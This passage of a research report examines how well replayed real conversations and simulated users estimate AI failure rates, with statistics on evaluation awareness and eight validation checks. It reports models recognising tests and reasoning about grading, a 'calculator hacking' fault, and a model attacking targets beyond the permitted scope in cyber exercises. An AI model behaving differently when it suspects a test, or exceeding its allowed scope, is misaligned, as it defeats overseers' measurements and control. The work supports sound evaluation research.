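Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations to separate the two likely sources of error. Because the histories came from GPT-5.4 itself, any gap between simulated and real rates must come mainly from the conditions under which it wrote its replies. Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, also appeared in this comparison. With perfectly realistic conditions, the largest remaining error would have been about a factor of 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the real product, and they have since fixed it.

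This result is partly reassuring for synthetic dialogues, because histories from another model distorted the estimates much less than one might fear, at least between two closely related models. But it also means that even a perfectly realistic simulated user wouldn't guarantee a good estimate, because the failure rate can still be badly wrong if the target model has different tools or instructions in the test than in the product.

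Tools are particularly difficult to replay. A coding assistant may search files, run programs and send requests over a network, and letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools' responses, so the method still relies on simulation, though of tools rather than users. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge model saw a real and a simulated continuation of each session and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6 percent of the time when the imitator had no extra help. This rose to 49.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, when the imitator also had the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, examples of earlier tool responses, and read-only access to network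 services.

The real rate also changes over time. While one model was in use, the rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week than it changed between successive models. Some of this variation probably comes from changes OpenAI made to the models' instructions during those periods.

### Evaluation awareness

Real histories may also make a test harder for a model to recognize. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness for GPT-5.2 in three ways. First, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each conversation and classified it as real use or a test. Second, a monitor searched the model's private reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. Third, they measured *metagaming*, a broader category that covers any reasoning about how the model will be graded or watched.

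| | Real use | Replayed conversations | Alignment tests | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | about 100% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% | 0% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9–76.0% | 0.8–29.1% |

The classifier's reasoning suggests that it relied mostly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to save the answer as "solution.py". In most of the real conversations it misclassified as tests, users were trying out what the model could do or asking for help with schoolwork.

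The traditional tests in this comparison were coding tasks, maths competitions, research questions and staged situations designed to tempt a model into deception or cheating. None was a chat with a simulated user, so the near-100 percent detection rate doesn't carry over to synthetic dialogues. A message like "sertraline, since spring. been fine all week" from a simulated Marek has none of the format features that made those tests easy to detect.

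Simulated users may also differ from real ones in other ways. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that a trained classifier can usually tell simulated users' messages from real ones. A target model may not notice the difference without such training, and if it does, it may not behave differently. Running the same detector on real and simulated conversations about the same subjects would show whether the model notices. Comparing what the model does when it suspects a test with what it does when it doesn't would show whether its behavior changes.

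Replaying real material doesn't always prevent evaluation awareness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes replaying 54,218 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra. The model's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6 percent of the replays, compared with 2.8 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76 percent in the original sessions. Several models had produced those sessions, so Astra may mention tests more often than they did. The simulated tools may also be a cause, since a judge model picked Astra's replayed session as the real one only 42.6 percent of the time.

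In this replay, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer flags. This is good evidence that awareness stated in the reasoning doesn't explain the difference, although a model might recognize a test without mentioning it.

A model's awareness that it may be in a test can also make it look more dangerous than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises, where it sometimes attacked targets outside the permitted scope. Its reasoning often included the possibility that the environment might be simulated. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real, the exercise overstates the danger. The institute says it is still unclear how much this belief affected Astra's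 behaviour.

### What a replay leaves out

Each replay stops after one reply. If the new model asks Marek whether he is still taking his tablets, the conversation ends before he can answer, and the evaluator can't see how the model would have used the answer. The result is an average over single replies, which can't show how many whole conversations contain a failure, or whether the model would have corrected itself.

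A replay also lacks the user's reaction, which can reveal that something went wrong, so an audit has to rely on the reply alone. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using language models to find unknown faults from how people respond to a reply. According to Williams and colleagues, a replay audit would still have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 introduced it, but this is a single, fairly common fault, and they found it in retrospect.

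Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates in preliminary experiments, but they give no figures. The finding is plausible because they were estimating average rates per reply, and many of the sampled histories may already have contained several real turns. It is little evidence of whether further turns help an evaluator find failures that appear only late in a conversation. OpenAI itself names this as a possible area for improvement.

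The sample also excludes business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who don't allow OpenAI to use their conversations to improve its models. Someone who has told nobody that he stopped taking his antidepressant might well prefer a temporary chat, and a conversation that includes a photo of the packet would be excluded too.

Rare harms are hard to measure even in a very large sample. OpenAI puts the limit of its experiments at about one case in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Failures in rare situations are also hard to measure. If one message in 20,000 comes from a person who has secretly stopped taking an antidepressant, a sample of 200,000 contains about ten of them. A model that mishandles a tenth of such cases would produce about one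 failure, too few to estimate the failure rate. With a simulated user, testers can run the same scenario a thousand times.

OpenAI still uses simulated users to test long conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. In the tests reported in the Astra system card, a judge labels every reply the model gives. The simulated users are deliberately adversarial, and OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use.

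### Replaying public logs

Williams and colleagues tested whether evaluators without private logs could use WildChat instead, using 100,000 conversations each for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The WildChat forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9 percent of comparisons, where guessing would give 50 percent. That is not accurate enough to settle a close comparison.

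Sheahan and Carroll extended the test to five models and 19 behaviours. The correlation between WildChat rates and real rates was 0.65 on a logarithmic scale, and 95 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. For six behaviours that are most relevant when a model uses tools or works through a long task, errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest, probably because the old conversations contain little work of that kind. Yet WildChat reproduced calculator hacking, one of the six, at close to its real rate in GPT-5.1, so messages written years earlier can evidently elicit a new fault in a new model.

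Some of the graders use a model's private reasoning to decide whether the model was being deceptive, but outside evaluators usually can't read that reasoning. When Williams and colleagues withheld it, the average error for the nine behaviours graded this way rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

WildChat's main drawback for multi-turn testing is that most of its conversations are short. Its assistant replies also come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so its histories differ more from what a current model would have written than GPT-5.2's histories differ from GPT-5.4's. The figures for its accuracy apply only to OpenAI's models. Sheahan and Carroll also ran WildChat prompts on models from three other developers, but without those developers' private logs they couldn't compare the results with real use.

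## Checks before synthetic dialogues stand in for real ones

Most evaluators outside the large laboratories can't replay recent private conversations. If they use synthetic dialogues instead, they need other evidence that the results would hold with real users. There is no agreed way to get that evidence, and Kruff and colleagues note that researchers share little understanding of what makes a good simulator or how to evaluate one. Eight checks can each supply part of it. It makes sense to start with the inexpensive ones, which can catch dialogues that no longer contain the seed prompt's question before anyone pays a psychiatrist to assess them.

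Before each check, the evaluator should decide how large an error is acceptable. Finding no significant difference does not count as passing, because a small sample will rarely reveal one. *Wrong Together* (2026), a study of population estimates from simulated participants, uses an *equivalence test*, which a simulation passes only if the confidence interval for its error lies entirely within a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of two percentage points, an estimated error of 0.5 with an interval from −4 to 5 fails. An error of 1 with an interval from 0.4 to 1.6 passes, although it differs significantly from zero.

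### The seed's meaning survives

Two people separately read a random sample of dialogues and write down what the user wants and what makes the request risky. They compare their notes with the evaluator's notes on the seed. If they find no semantic drift in 300 dialogues, the evaluator can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent have drifted. That is enough if the differences in failure rate that matter are much larger than one percentage point.

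The readers need to work from the finished dialogue, not from the simulated user's instructions. In *K-Bench*, Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2026) tested how chatbots handle conversations about suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse. To choose transcripts for clinicians to rate, they read what had come up in each one, because details in a simulated patient's case description may never emerge in a conversation of limited length.

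Discarding dialogues in which a detail never emerged can also remove real failures. Marek might never mention that he has stopped taking his tablets. If the target model never asked, the dialogue has exposed a fault in the model and should be kept. It should be discarded only if the model asked and Marek dodged the question against his instructions, because the fault is then in the simulator.

A dialogue can keep the seed's meaning perfectly and still be one that no real person would have.

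### Blind readers find the dialogues plausible

In this check, readers who know the kind of user in question rate a mixture of real and synthetic dialogues without knowing which is which. Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* with group chats in which teenagers bully a classmate. Three researchers rated 99 excerpts of 20 messages each, taken from 9 authentic and 24 generated chats. The authentic chats came from teenagers playing assigned roles, so they are not recordings of actual bullying. The last column of the table comes from a language model's labels on the full set of chats.

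| Who wrote the chat | Plausible exchange between teenagers (1–5) | Realistic roles (1–5) | Victim's supporters' messages that defend or apologise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teenagers | 4.38 | 4.51 | 25% |
| Llama 3.3 | 4.36 | 4.40 | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 4.11 | 3.94 | 71% |
| Grok 2 | 4.04 | 4.71 | 99% |

The raters found Llama's chats as plausible as the teenagers' and Grok's roles more realistic than the teenagers'. But the victim's supporters defended or apologised three to four times as often in the generated chats as in the teenagers'. A reader can judge from an excerpt whether such an exchange might happen, but not how often it does.

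The ratings may also have been too coarse to detect a difference. The three raters agreed on plausibility no more than chance would predict (Fleiss' kappa of −0.03, where 1 is perfect agreement). Kazemi and colleagues argue that kappa is misleading when nearly all the ratings are 4 or 5, and report 0.86 on a measure that adjusts for this. Both figures can be right, because the raters agreed that almost everything looked plausible but not on which excerpts looked more plausible than others. An evaluator can guard against this problem by adding deliberately bad dialogues. The synthetic dialogues pass if readers both rate them within the tolerance of the real ones and rate the bad ones clearly lower.

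Having a language model rate the dialogues saves money, but its ratings may not show whether synthetic dialogues resemble real ones. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026), a benchmark for assistants that use software tools, used GPT-4o mini to score the user's side of conversations on seven qualities, including realism and clarity. The simulated user scored 0.851 out of 1, while human-written dialogues from an older benchmark scored 0.772, after the researchers removed 54 that were one line long. On realism alone, the simulated user scored 0.766 and the human-written dialogues scored 0.610.

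The simulated conversations were longer, had more follow-up questions, and involved different assistants and tools, so Gholami and colleagues don't conclude that their simulator is more human than people. They also suggest that the judge scored cooperative, wordy messages as fluent. If so, it gives higher scores to the habits that distinguish simulated users from real ones in realsim, and an evaluator who picked a simulator by this score could easily pick a less realistic one.

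The same judge gave two simulators nearly equal overall scores, 0.858 and 0.862, although one mentioned only half as many concrete details per message, such as names and identifiers. Gholami and colleagues point out that a vague user is hard to penalise. If a simulated Marek never names his drug, for example, the judge can't mark the name as wrong.

### Distributions match real logs

Counting what users do shows what readers of single excerpts miss. The evaluator sorts real and simulated messages into the same categories and compares the proportions. A convenient summary is the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the differences:

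$$\text{TV}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x \big|P(x) - Q(x)\big|$$

Here $P(x)$ is the share of real users in category $x$, and $Q(x)$ the share of simulated ones. Suppose the target model has asked the user which antidepressant they take, and the next messages fall into four categories (these numbers are invented):

| What the user does next | Real | Simulated | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
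| Answers the question only | 50% | 60% | 10 |
| Answers and volunteers more | 10% | 30% | 20 |
| Ignores the question | 25% | 5% | 20 |
| Leaves | 15% | 5% | 10 |

The differences add up to 60 points, so the distance is 0.30, which means 30 percent of the simulated users would have to act differently for the proportions to match.

The distance also limits the error in a failure rate. If failure depends only on which of these four things the user does, the simulated and real rates can differ by at most 30 percentage points. The error is usually much smaller. For example, if the target model fails with 2 percent of users who volunteer more and 10 percent of everyone else, its failure rate is 9.2 percent with the real users and 7.6 percent with the simulated ones.

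However, a failure may depend on something the categories leave out. Sorting dialogues into categories can only hide differences between the synthetic and real sets, so the distance between the full dialogues is at least as large as the distance between their category frequencies. A small distance between those frequencies is reassuring only about the behaviours the evaluator counted.

Chance also produces some distance. With only 50 real conversations in the proportions above, even a perfect simulator would be about 0.09 away on average. To roughly estimate how much of the distance is noise, the evaluator can split the real conversations at random into two halves and measure the distance between them.

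**Which behaviours to count.** *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) measures words per message, messages per session, variety of vocabulary, and the shares of messages that contain questions or code. It also measures what share of the information needed for the task comes from the user and what share from the assistant. For a safety test, this last measure is probably more useful than the first five, since the antidepressant case depends on whether Marek or the target model first brings up stopping the tablets. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) groups similar behaviours automatically instead of using a preset list. It then compares how often real and simulated users show each group of behaviours, which may reveal differences that nobody thought to look for.

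Some summaries keep the pattern of a behaviour but not its amount. In the bullying chats, Grok came closest of the three models to the authentic distribution of toxic language across roles, with bullies more toxic than victims in about the right proportion. But it was also furthest from the authentic amount, because every role was far too toxic.

The choice of reference conversations matters as much as the choice of measure. *PersonaForge* (Lv, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 16,000 sessions with AI agents, 76 percent of which had at least two user messages. Users corrected the agent in 39 percent of those longer sessions. In the WildChat sample described earlier, two thirds of the conversations had two user turns or fewer. A simulator that matched one of these collections would not match the other, so the evaluator needs logs from the kind of product under test. *PersonaForge* identified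 corrections by searching for words such as "error" and "fix", which also appear in ordinary coding requests. The evaluator has to apply the same search to the simulated messages, and even then the misidentified corrections cancel out only if they are about equally common in the real and simulated messages.

Vowels and colleagues compared their simulated patients with 50 real conversations, containing 1,151 user turns, between people and a mental-health chatbot called Amanda. They split the users' text into pieces of about 20 words, converted each piece into numbers that represent its meaning, and measured how far the simulated pieces were in meaning from the real ones. They found substantial overlap and concluded that the simulated patients are a realistic basis for comparing chatbots.

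The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion. Amanda's users were speaking, and people don't speak the way they type. Cutting everything into pieces of similar size removes differences in message length, which were among the largest differences in realsim. Amanda's studies also excluded people at risk, so the comparison covers only conversations without risk, whereas 160 of the 200 test cases involve it. Four models played the patient and got similar results. They may all be equally realistic, or the measure may be too coarse to separate them. Running the measure on a deliberately unrealistic patient would help show which explanation is right.

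### A classifier struggles to tell real from synthetic

A classifier can detect differences between real and simulated conversations that the evaluator did not list. The evaluator trains it on some conversations of each kind and tests it on others, with no user appearing in both sets.

If half the conversations are real, the best possible classifier is right in a share $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + \text{TV})$ of cases, where TV is the total variation distance between the real and synthetic conversations. At a distance of 0.30, the best possible accuracy is 65 percent. Conversely, if a classifier is right 92 percent of the time, the distance is at least 0.84.

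Accuracy close to 50 percent proves much less, because a better classifier might still succeed. The evaluator should therefore confirm that the same classifier can detect a simulator known to be poor. The classifier should also fail to separate two random groups of real users. If it can separate them, it is relying on something other than realism, such as a difference in topics or dates.

*SWE-WhatIf* uses a language model, GPT-6 Luna, as the judge instead of a trained classifier. The judge reads two versions of an interaction with a coding agent, one with the real user and one with a simulated user, and picks the one it classifies as real. If it is right in $p$ percent of comparisons, the "Turing distance" is $|p - 50|$. A simulator given only a goal scored 42.2 on single messages and 44.4 on whole sessions, which presumably means the judge was right about 92 and 94 percent of the time.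 The absolute value makes sense because a judge that almost always picks the simulator has also detected a consistent difference.

Failing this check doesn't disqualify a simulator. The classifier may be relying on punctuation that doesn't affect the target model, and ConvApparel's simulators were very easy to recognize although some reacted in roughly the right direction. The classifier is more useful for finding which features distinguish simulated messages from real ones. The evaluator can then change one of those features, such as by shortening the messages, and rerun the safety test. If the target model's failure rate stays the same, that feature probably doesn't matter for that model.

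### Reactions change as real users' do

To check effect fidelity, an evaluator needs at least two kinds of assistant reply and a record of how real users responded to each. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* finds replies where an agent's action produced an error, labels the user's next message as positive or negative, and compares how these labels change after errors for real and simulated users. Huang's stance gap applies the same idea to challenges and endorsements.

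Checking that a simulator reproduces an effect takes more data than comparing averages. Suppose real users push back after 20 percent of challenges and 8 percent of endorsements, a difference of 12 points, and the evaluator wants to show that the simulator's difference is within five points of that. With 100 conversations of each kind for both real and simulated users, the standard error of the comparison is nearly seven points, so even a perfect simulator couldn't pass. Roughly 1,500 of each kind would give it a reasonable chance of passing, and the evaluator would need more to be confident of a pass.

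Evaluators without such logs can still run a weaker version of this check. Kruff and colleagues describe validating a simulator with "testers", sets of systems whose relative performance is already known. A safety evaluator could compare a target model with a copy instructed to skip follow-up questions, and see whether the copy performs worse with the simulated users. Google DeepMind's human study had participants talk to two versions of one chatbot, and adding simulated users to such a design would allow a direct comparison between simulated and human users.

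Breaking the results down by position in the conversation also helps, because an average over all turns would hide when each simulator goes wrong. In *SWE-WhatIf*, one simulator tended to make requests too early in the session, another made extra requests in the middle, and a third was too passive throughout.

The main limit is that a simulator may respond correctly to the changes the evaluator tested but wrongly to others. For example, a simulated patient may get suitably annoyed at useless answers, but recognize as false a confident answer that would have reassured a real patient.

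### Results survive a change of simulator

The evaluator runs the same seeds and target models with several simulators, preferably from different developers, and checks whether the conclusion holds. A ranking holds if the models stay in the same order, and a frequency holds if the rates stay within the tolerance. The tolerance is hard to meet, given that the failure rate in *CompanionSafe* more than tripled between its mildest and harshest simulated users.

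When simulators disagree, at least one of them must be wrong, but simulators that agree may still share an error, as Zhou and colleagues warned about overly cooperative simulated customers. *Wrong Together* makes the same point about simulated populations, and adds that part of a shared error may cancel in comparisons between groups. It suggests spending the money for human assessment on the estimates where the models disagree most. That rule also needs checking against human data, because it will miss any error the models share.

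A narrow confidence interval doesn't show that the simulated failure rate is close to the real one. A 4 percent failure rate in 5,000 simulated dialogues has a 95 percent interval of about 3.5 to 4.5 percent, even if the rate in real dialogues is far outside that range. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026), which reports twelve studies of simulated feedback with industry partners, states that its intervals describe variation within the simulation and don't measure the gap between simulated and real users.

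### The judge agrees with qualified people

Even realistic dialogues give a wrong failure rate if the judge mislabels them. To check the judge, people with relevant expertise label a sample of dialogues without seeing the judge's labels.

Vowels and colleagues did this on an unusually large scale. Six clinicians from three branches of psychology practised on five transcripts, then rated 151 others. At least three clinicians rated each transcript, answering detailed questions such as whether the chatbot had explored how immediate a risk was. The researchers took the most common answer to each question as the consensus and reviewed disagreements. The judge, GPT-4o, matched the consensus on 94.2 percent of 6,751 items, while pairs of clinicians agreed with each other on 89.4 percent. The researchers conclude that the judge applied the rubric more consistently than individual clinicians.

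The two percentages measure different things, because the consensus has already averaged out some of the clinicians' mistakes. If each clinician independently answers any yes-or-no question correctly with probability $c$, two clinicians agree with probability $c^2 + (1-c)^2$, which is 89.4 percent when $c$ is 94.4 percent. On these assumptions, a single clinician would be about as accurate as the judge. That is a good result for a judge that scores thousands of conversations, but it isn't evidence that the judge is better than a clinician.

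The overall figure also combines easy items with hard ones. The judge matched the consensus on every item about clinical judgement, but on only 87.0 percent of items about exploring risk and 77.5 percent of ratings of suicide risk severity. Clinicians found these harder as well. The chatbots differed most on exploring risk, so the judge was less reliable on the items that most distinguished them.

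When failures are rare, overall agreement says little. If 4 percent of dialogues are unsafe, a judge that labels everything safe agrees with the experts 96 percent of the time. The evaluator needs two other numbers: the share $r$ of unsafe dialogues that the judge catches, and the share $e$ of safe dialogues that it wrongly flags. If $F$ is the true failure rate, the judge will report

$$F_{\text{judge}} = rF + e(1-F).$$

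With $F = 4$ percent, $r = 90$ percent and $e = 3$ percent, the judge flags 6.5 percent of dialogues, and 44 percent of these are safe. Yet its labels match the experts' on 96.7 percent of all dialogues. To estimate $r$, the experts need to see enough unsafe dialogues, so the sample should contain extra dialogues that the judge flagged as well as a random selection of those it passed.

Each label needs its own check. In *ToolTurns*, a judge agreed with people fairly well on whether an assistant had completed a task (kappa 0.68) and less well on dialogue quality (0.53). The rankings of nine assistants by quality and by completed tasks correlated at only 0.23, so an evaluator might learn very little about one of these labels from a judge that experts trust on the other.

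### Scores agree with a real sample

The last check directly compares failure rates with real and simulated users. The evaluator draws scenarios at random, has a real person and a simulated user each go through them with the same target model, and judges all the dialogues the same way. The simulation passes if the two failure rates differ by no more than the tolerance.

Real conversations about dangerous subjects are difficult to collect before release. It would be wrong, for example, to ask people who have secretly stopped their medication to try out an untested model. Evaluators can instead recruit people with similar past experience to play the part, or wait for conversations that users agree to share after release. But a volunteer playing a part is also a kind of simulated user, and shared conversations arrive too late to influence the release.

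If the rates differ, the real sample can be used to correct the simulated one. Let $f$ be 1 when a simulated dialogue fails and 0 otherwise, and let $y$ be the same for a real one. With $N$ scenarios that only simulated users went through, and $n$ separate scenarios run both ways, the corrected failure rate is

$$\hat{F} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j - f_j).$$

The first term is the simulated rate. The second is the average amount by which the simulation was too low where both results are available. This is an application of prediction-powered inference, which combines a small set of real measurements with many machine predictions (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, *Prediction-Powered Inference*, 2023). Its confidence intervals are valid even if the predictions are inaccurate, but accurate predictions make them narrower.

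Suppose that 4 percent of simulated dialogues fail across 5,000 scenarios. In 400 other scenarios, each run with both a real and a simulated dialogue, 26 of the real dialogues fail (6.5 percent) and 18 of the simulated ones fail (4.5 percent). The simulated rate is two percentage points too low in those 400 scenarios, so the corrected rate for the 5,000 is 6.0 percent.

How precise this is depends on whether the *same* scenarios failed. Suppose 10 failed both ways. Then 16 failed only with the real user, 8 failed only with the simulated one, and the other 366 passed both ways. The standard error is

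$$\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(f)}{N} + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(y-f)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.0384}{5000} + \frac{0.0596}{400}} \approx 0.0125,$$

or 1.25 percentage points. The 400 real dialogues alone give 6.5 percent with a standard error of 1.23 points. Adding 5,400 simulated dialogues has made the estimate very slightly *less* precise.

If 17 of the 18 simulated failures had also been real ones, the standard error would have been 0.83 points, and the evaluator would have needed about 880 real dialogues to reach that precision without the simulation. The simulator's average error is two points in both cases, but synthetic dialogues add precision only when their outcomes agree closely with real ones case by case.

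*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a refinement that limits the damage when agreement is poor by multiplying every $f$ by a weight $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0$ the simulation has no effect, and $\lambda = 1$ gives the formula above. With a suitable weight, the variance is never larger than that of the real data alone. In the example with 10 shared failures, the best weight is about 0.48, which gives a rate of 6.3 percent and a standard error of 1.12 points. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) expresses such gains as an *effective sample size*, the number of real measurements that would give an equally narrow interval. Here it is about 480, so the simulated dialogues together add as much precision as roughly 80 more real ones.

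Close agreement is hard to achieve even with an excellent simulator, because the same person might get a safe reply on one attempt and an unsafe one on the next. If every scenario had the same 6 percent chance of failing, simulated and real failures would coincide only by luck. Running each scenario many times with the simulated user and using the average as $f$ removes some of this noise and helps most when some scenarios are much riskier than others.

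The pairs also have to be genuine. *Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations* (2026) notes that simulated personas may resemble a population overall even when nobody can reliably match each one to a particular user. Without these matches, the evaluator can compare the real and simulated averages but gains no precision from the simulation.

The correction has other conditions. The scenarios run with both real people and the simulator must come from the same distribution as the rest, as *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) sets out. If volunteers only take on the milder cases, the measured error won't apply to the severe ones. The simulator should not have been trained or adjusted on the 400 real dialogues. The usual formula for the confidence interval becomes unreliable in small samples, and 26 failures may be too few, so resampling the data is safer.

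A correction measured with one target model may also be wrong for the next. If the new model asks more questions, a simulator that volunteers too much information will make it look only slightly safer than it is, so adding two points would overstate its failure rate. Each new model therefore needs at least a small sample of its own real dialogues.

### Which checks each use requires

The following table is a synthesis of the evidence on each check, and not an established standard.

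| Check | Finding failures | Ranking models | Estimating frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seed's meaning survives | For every failure reported | On a random sample | On a random sample |
| Blind readers find the dialogues plausible | For every failure reported | Helpful | Helpful |
| Distributions match real logs | Not required | For behaviours that affect some models more than others | Required |
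| A classifier struggles | Not required | Helpful for finding differences to test | Helpful for finding differences to test |
| Reactions change as real users' do | Not required | Required | Required |
| Results survive a change of simulator | Not required, though more simulators may find more failures | Required for the order | Required for the rates |
| The judge agrees with qualified people | An expert confirms every failure reported | Required, with similar error rates for every model | Required, with missed failures and false alarms measured separately |
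| Scores agree with a real sample | Not required | Required for at least a few of the models | Required for each target model |
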